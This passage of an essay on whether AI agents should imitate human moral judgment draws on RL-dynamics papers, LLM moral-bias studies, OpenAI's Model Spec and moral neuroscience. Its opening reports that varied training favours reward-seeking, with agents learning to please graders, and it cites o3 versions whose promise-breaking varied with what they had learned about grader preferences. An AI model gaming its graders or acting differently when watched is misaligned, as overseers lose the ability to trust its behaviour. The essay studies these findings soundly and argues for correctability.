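Variety in training may be part of the explanation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), from the same month, presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as working out what the grader will reward. If 10,000 training episodes are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind earns reward in at most 100 episodes, whereas guessing what the grader will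 reward could earn it in all 10,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

The obvious fix for the program that learned to run right instead of seeking the coin is to vary the coin's location during training. But the prediction implies that this variety could favour an agent that pursues the reward itself. Replacing one reward with several doesn't remove the problem, since an agent can learn to please several graders.

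### How language models trade one value against another

Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing and then from human feedback, but they can make moral trade-offs differently from people. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder first compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models gave more altruistic answers than the people did when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They also showed a stronger omission bias, or preference for doing nothing, when a moral rule conflicted with cost-benefit reasoning.

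A second experiment changed the wording, so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting. Most of the models leaned towards "no" either way. People did not show this bias, though their judgments shift with the form of a question in other ways. A model that answers "no" both to "Should I report my colleague?" and to "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" ranks each option below the other, so no single function fits its answers. Both biases appeared again with everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

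Cheung, Maier and Lieder then compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots and concluded that this training probably causes the biases. If so, the models differ from human judgment partly because of the training meant to align them with people. The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and newer ones may not share these biases.

The o3 results from 2026 point to another difference. When a later version had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing a task, it broke the promise between 9% and 87% of the time, depending on what it had learned about its grader's preferences. People also behave better when someone is watching, so the difference may be one of degree. But a tradeoff between honesty and success that varies this much with the grader's preferences is hard to read as a moral weight. These were unfinished versions without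 safety training, so the figures don't describe the models that people use.

### Several values in order

OpenAI's Model Spec, which publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, shows how a developer can guide a model without a formula. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it means that models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of it, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

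The structure mixes several of the pictures of human morality. The firm boundaries work like vetoes. Faithfulness comes first, but it doesn't have strict lexical priority, because a user's instruction can't override the boundaries. The model has to balance the other values, and the Spec doesn't specify how to weigh, say, honesty against care. Training determines their relative weight in practice, so people can discover it only by testing the model.

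Edelman and colleagues criticise guidance of this kind, including an earlier version of the Model Spec, for lacking the structure to support reliable moral reasoning. They argue that vague principles fail in new situations and that developers then have to patch them one by one. They would prefer "thick" models of value, which record what a value is for and how it relates to other values, but they admit that such models are still mostly theoretical. Until these models exist, developers can use ordinary language to give reasons, which they can't do with a list of weights.

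### Design choices that the brain evidence can settle

An agent meant to reproduce human judgments must respond to how a harm comes about as well as to how many people it affects. This is the least controversial design choice, and the one the brain evidence supports most firmly. Patients with vmPFC damage seem to lose part of their response to how a harm comes about, and their judgments change specifically in cases where that response matters.

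Designers also have good reason not to use one set of average weights for everybody, because people's weights differed widely in the organ dilemma and some people seem to follow different strategies. Kim and colleagues' method of modelling individuals within a group suits this variety better than a single reward does, provided the formula also allows compromises. The weights should also depend on the situation, since people are less reluctant to profit from a stranger's pain when choosing between losses.

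The vmPFC seems to matter more for acquiring morality than for using it later, so the teaching signals a system learns from may matter as much as the mechanisms it ends up with. This developmental evidence is a reason to pursue the research that Byrnes proposes, though it doesn't show which signals engineers should use.

The scans leave open whether an agent should have one objective or several, since separate brain correlates like those Zoh and colleagues found are compatible with a single total. They also leave open whether the ideal should be agreement or total welfare.

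The evidence also doesn't settle whether people's strongest prohibitions are vetoes or very large weights. The difference matters because an agent whose aversion to killing is large but finite will kill if the stakes are high enough. An agent that makes millions of decisions may eventually face such stakes, even though no experimenter would offer them. Engineers have to decide whether they want that behaviour, and they can't determine the answer from brain data.

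## Whether artificial agents should copy human moral judgment

An engineer who can't decide whether an agent should ever kill might try to find out how people decide, and build the agent to work the same way. The argument for doing so is short:

1. Human moral judgment works in way X.
2. An artificial agent should share human morality.
3. Therefore the agent should work in way X.

X might be a weighted sum, a veto, two competing processes or a set of shortcuts to an agreement.

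### From the brain to a design

For most of these candidates, nobody yet knows whether the first premise is true. Even dual-process theory, which has a lot of evidence behind it, may describe the brain wrongly. *Greene's dual-process moral psychology and the modularity of mind* (Bammel, 2024) argues that Greene's version requires two separate modules in different parts of the brain. Some neuroscientists instead regard the brain as one interconnected system in which specialised networks form and change over time. On that view, the networks still differ in what they mostly do, but they don't form two independent processes that an agent could copy. Bammel leaves open which view is right, and thinks the choice depends partly on what scientists count as a good explanation.

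An agent may not need separate modules for the two types of processing. In a passage Bammel quotes, Greene accepts that a computer could run both on a single system.

The second premise is a claim about what ought to happen, so brain experiments alone cannot establish it. Bruni, Mameli and Rini (2014), in *The science of morality and its normative implications*, pose a dilemma for anyone who expects brain science to improve moral judgment. One of their examples is the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, who hopes that researchers will discover an ethics built into the human brain, so that people can live by it more consciously. If living this way is supposed to be morally better, we need a reason to trust the built-in ethics, and it would be circular to draw that reason from the same ethics. If it is only supposed to be more useful, for instance by reducing conflict, someone has to show that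 it has this effect in modern societies, which is hard to do.

The same dilemma applies to artificial agents. One argument for having them share human morality is that it is correct, but we need an independent reason to think so. Another is that sharing it would make them safer, which requires evidence about agents as well as brains.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "share" means. If the agent only has to reach the same verdicts as people, it needn't work as they do, since a veto and a weighted sum can agree on every case anyone has tested. If it has to use the same process, the conclusion follows, but only because the second premise already contains it. If it has to pursue the same ideal, it may need to work differently, because a shortcut that suits a person with little time and memory may not suit a machine.

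### Verdicts, process and ideal

People's neglect of large numbers of victims shows how far apart these targets can be. Kanwal and colleagues cite research in which concern for victims fails to keep pace with their number. Suppose, to take an extreme version, that people can keep only ten victims in mind and treat any larger number as ten. A relief agency can fund one of three rescues, each of which saves everyone or no one. The last three columns multiply the chance of success by the number of people counted:

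| Rescue | People at risk | Chance of success | Counting up to 10 | Counting up to 1,000 | Counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 10 | 90% | **9** | 9 | 9 |
| Town | 1,000 | 60% | 6 | **600** | 600 |
| Region | 100,000 | 30% | 3 | 300 | **30,000** |

An agent that copies people's verdicts funds the village. An agent that uses the same process as people but has enough memory for 1,000 victims funds the town. If the ideal is to save as many lives as possible on average, an agent that pursues it funds the region. All three agents agree when no rescue involves more than ten people, so an engineer who tested them only on rescues that small couldn't tell them apart.

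The last column assumes a particular ideal. Someone might hold instead that each person's claim counts separately and that claims never add up. A villager loses a 90% chance of rescue if the money goes elsewhere, while nobody in the town or the region loses more than a 60% chance. On this view, the villagers have the strongest claims, so people are right to favour the village even though they do so by ignoring how many people each option would save. We therefore have to choose an ideal before we can call that neglect a mistake.

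The function of morality isn't necessarily an ideal for artificial agents to follow. Greene (2014) argues in *The rise of moral cognition* that morality is unified at the functional level. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene (2017) writes that people evolved to cooperate within groups because teamwork helped their group outcompete others. An agent that faithfully served this function would help one group outcompete the rest.

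### Imitation and human limits

Kanwal and colleagues argue against training agents to imitate human judgments, because the agents would reproduce human limits. In their view, people may neglect distant strangers because they have to ration their attention, not because they have bad values. A machine with more capacity has no reason to ration it in the same way. Kanwal and colleagues would rather copy how moral competence grows with resources, as when children gradually learn to consider more people and points of view. In the relief example, the agent would widen its scope from the village towards the region as its memory grows.

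This works only if limited capacity causes the neglect. A person who gives strangers no weight would ignore them even with unlimited memory. Kanwal and colleagues leave the choice of values open, so engineers who follow their advice still have to decide what the agent should value. Experiments could help identify the cause of the neglect by giving people plenty of time and a clear display of the victims. If people then attend more to large numbers, capacity was probably part of the problem, but if nothing changes, they may not care about the victims.

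A partial increase in capacity can also do harm. According to Bruni and colleagues, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer doubts that trying to approximate an ideal calculation brings people closer to the best outcome, and thinks that simple rules usually do better in the real world. The social network moderator example supports him, since looking two steps ahead led to a worse choice than the simple rule "sanction only extremists" would have.

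But Gigerenzer's argument doesn't show that agents should copy human rules. He accepts that the same rule can have good results in one setting and bad results in another. "Leave the default alone" produces many organ donors where people are donors unless they opt out, and few where they have to opt in. "Do what most of your group does" produces racist behaviour in a racist society. So a rule that works for people may work badly for an agent in a different position.

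### Automatic responses to unfamiliar problems

Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer have given a more specific reason not to copy people, which is that some of their automatic responses don't deserve trust. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, reconstructs an early version of the argument:

1. The emotional processing behind deontological judgments responds to whether a harm is personal, like a push, or impersonal, like the throw of a switch.
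2. That difference is morally irrelevant.
3. So deontological judgments respond to something morally irrelevant, and we should trust them less than utilitarian ones.

Berker doubts the first step because of a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Five people sit on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. Pushing the turntable moves them out of the way but crushes a bystander. Kamm thinks the push is permissible, although it is a personal harm by Greene's original criteria. Deontological judgments must therefore respond to something else, and when philosophers find out what it is, they may decide that it matters morally. The conclusion also requires that utilitarian judgments don't have a similar fault, but a critic could say that they ignore the fact that the people who lose are not the people who gain.

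Berker's main objection is that the neuroscience adds nothing to the argument, which is just as convincing without the word "emotional" in its first step. The argument depends on the claim that personal harm is no worse than impersonal harm, which nobody can test with a brain scan. Berker does allow that scans can provide clues. If a brain region that responds to a dilemma also responds differently to intended and unintended acts in other settings, philosophers might look into whether intention explains the judgment. They would still have to decide whether intention matters morally.

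Greene published a revised version of the argument in 2014, which *Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020) describes. In this version, automatic responses work well only if trial and error has shaped them, whether through evolution, culture or a person's own life. A problem is unfamiliar if people have too little evolutionary, cultural or personal experience with it. Greene says it would take a "cognitive miracle" for automatic responses to handle such a problem reliably. He concludes that people should lean towards utilitarian answers to unfamiliar problems, because deontological judgments come mainly from automatic responses and utilitarian ones mainly from conscious reasoning. His examples of unfamiliar problems include climate change, global poverty and the trolley dilemmas.

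Greene has since explained the idea in terms of learning. A good intuition requires representative data and a trainer whose feedback matches the learner's values. Intuitions about the footbridge dilemma lack representative data, because people learn about violence in a world where it nearly always does harm, while the dilemma stipulates that one violent act has the best possible result. Greene compares people who refuse to push with the sated rats that kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. If he is right, an agent trained on people's answers to such dilemmas would copy a habit learned in a different environment.

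Dale objects that "unfamiliar" is too unclear to support this conclusion. Nobody evolved to drive a car, but a learner driver can already judge distances and has usually been a passenger for years. Disease is an ancient problem, but each patient's circumstances are new. Nearly every problem is partly familiar, and Greene doesn't specify how much experience is enough. Dale would abandon the concept altogether. That seems too strong, since storing nuclear waste for thousands of years is clearly less familiar than returning a borrowed tool. The footbridge case is less clear, because people know a good deal about pushing and killing. Novelty alone doesn't make an intuition unreliable either. Greene himself mentions that chess experts can see good moves intuitively, and they must often do so in positions they have never met.

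The link between deontological judgments and automatic responses is also doubtful, given the experiments in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms.

Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, argues that the science is still irrelevant in the new version. One example is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is harder to justify than harming them as a side effect. The philosopher Warren Quinn defended it by arguing that using people in this way puts them under someone else's control, which is wrong among free and equal people. If a defence like this succeeds, it doesn't matter that an automatic response pushes people towards the same view. If every defence fails, we already have reason to doubt the doctrine without any psychology. Lott concedes only that science can reveal when our judgments depend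 on something we consider irrelevant, such as whether the force that hits the victim comes from someone's muscles.

I think Lott's dilemma leaves out the usual situation, in which a person has a strong intuition and only half a justification for it.

Learning how an intuition arose can change how much weight it deserves. Similarly, a navigator who learns that someone calibrated a compass next to a large magnet should trust it less, even without another way to find north. But the useful information is what the person learned from, not where in the brain the response occurs. Berker's objection to the neuroscience therefore still holds, even if Greene is right to distrust some intuitions.

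When a problem is unlike anything in its training, an agent can often stop and ask someone, an option that the trolley stories rule out. Its designers therefore don't have to choose between a human reflex and a utilitarian calculation.

### The case for staying close to human judgment

Some moral intuitions that look like errors may reflect moral knowledge. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Greene discusses, argues that intuitions come from sophisticated learning systems and can draw on a lifetime of experience. One of his examples is a well-known story in which an adult brother and sister have sex once, with several forms of contraception, and come to no harm. Most people condemn them but struggle to explain why. Railton argues that the pair took a reckless risk with their relationship, and that the condemnation may be a sound response to that risk. An agent that dismissed every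 verdict people couldn't justify would lose this kind of knowledge. Greene largely agrees about this case, because human experience of incest is extensive, and describes their disagreement as one of emphasis.

Even the neglect of large numbers might sometimes protect people, because claims that a scheme will save a huge number of lives can easily be exaggerated. If the region's real chance of rescue were 0.005% instead of 30%, funding it would save five people on average, fewer than funding the village. An agent that counted everyone and believed the stated chance would make a bad mistake by funding the region, while a person who stopped counting at ten would avoid it.

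Copying human moral judgment also has practical advantages, even when that judgment is wrong. If a hospital's agent judges roughly as nurses do, a nurse can anticipate what it will do and spot a fault when it does something that seems wrong. If the agent departs from human judgment whenever it calculates that another choice is better, the nurse may be unable to tell a wise decision from a malfunction. That makes the agent harder to correct and gives people less reason to trust it.

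Suppose an agent and its overseers disagree about five of every hundred yes-or-no decisions, and the agent is right about three of the five. Following the agent leads to two mistakes, and following the overseers leads to three. But if each of the agent's mistakes does 10 units of harm because it is hard to reverse, and each of the overseers' mistakes does 1, following the agent does 20 units of harm and following the overseers does 3. The agent should get its way only if each of its mistakes does less than one and a half times as much harm as each of theirs.

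This argument concerns only how an agent acts, so the agent can still reach its own conclusions. The relief agency's agent could recommend the region, explain the numbers and let the staff decide. But the staff may reject good advice because they, too, underweight the number of victims. An agent also does not always have to imitate people to be predictable. People's answers shift with the wording of a question, so an agent that follows a few published rules could be easier to predict than one that copies people closely.

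### Whose judgment to copy

People disagree, so an engineer who wants to copy human judgment has to choose whose. An agent that followed the average majority of 51% in the website study by Awad and colleagues would push the man off the footbridge. If the website's visitors were even two percentage points more willing to push than people in general, a representative sample would have led to the opposite policy. Averaging people's weights is no safer, because people differed widely in the organ dilemma.

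One person's verdicts can vary as well. Sackris and Dale argue that moral verdicts depend partly on who is deciding and in what context, in ways people don't understand. If they are right, an engineer would have to choose which of a person's verdicts to copy.

The samples in the brain studies are narrower still. Some include only students or people from one country, and the study of hippocampal damage had just five patients. Such samples may be enough to find a brain region that nearly everyone uses in much the same way, but they are far too small and too uniform to set the weights for an agent that will serve people worldwide. Broad patterns are safer to copy than exact weights, since people in every country in the website study accepted the switch more often than the push.

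Greene argues that moral intuitions deal fairly well with selfishness inside a group but badly with conflicts between groups, because each group trains its members to share its views. If so, an agent that learned from one group's approval would take that group's side. Greene also argues that when moral intuitions conflict, they must be wrong at least half the time, but this is true only if the two sides are equally common. If 90 people in 100 are right and the other ten disagree, only a tenth of the intuitions are wrong. An engineer, however, can't tell from the numbers alone whether the 90 are right.

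Kanwal and colleagues think a disagreement can come only from how people divide their limited attention. If it does, an agent with more capacity might find an answer that both sides would accept if they could follow its reasoning. If the two sides have different values, extra capacity won't reconcile them, and the agent will need a fair procedure for deciding between them.

Copying today's verdicts could also preserve today's mistakes. Greene points out that the early utilitarians opposed slavery and defended women's rights against some of the firmest moral convictions of their time. An agent trained on those convictions would have argued against the utilitarians. American attitudes to same-sex marriage changed much faster, and Railton suggests that they did so largely because people came to empathise with gay relatives, friends and colleagues. An agent that copied how people learn might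 have changed with them, whereas one that copied their verdicts would have needed new data. If people come to rely on the agent's advice, any new verdicts that engineers collect will increasingly repeat what the agent told them.
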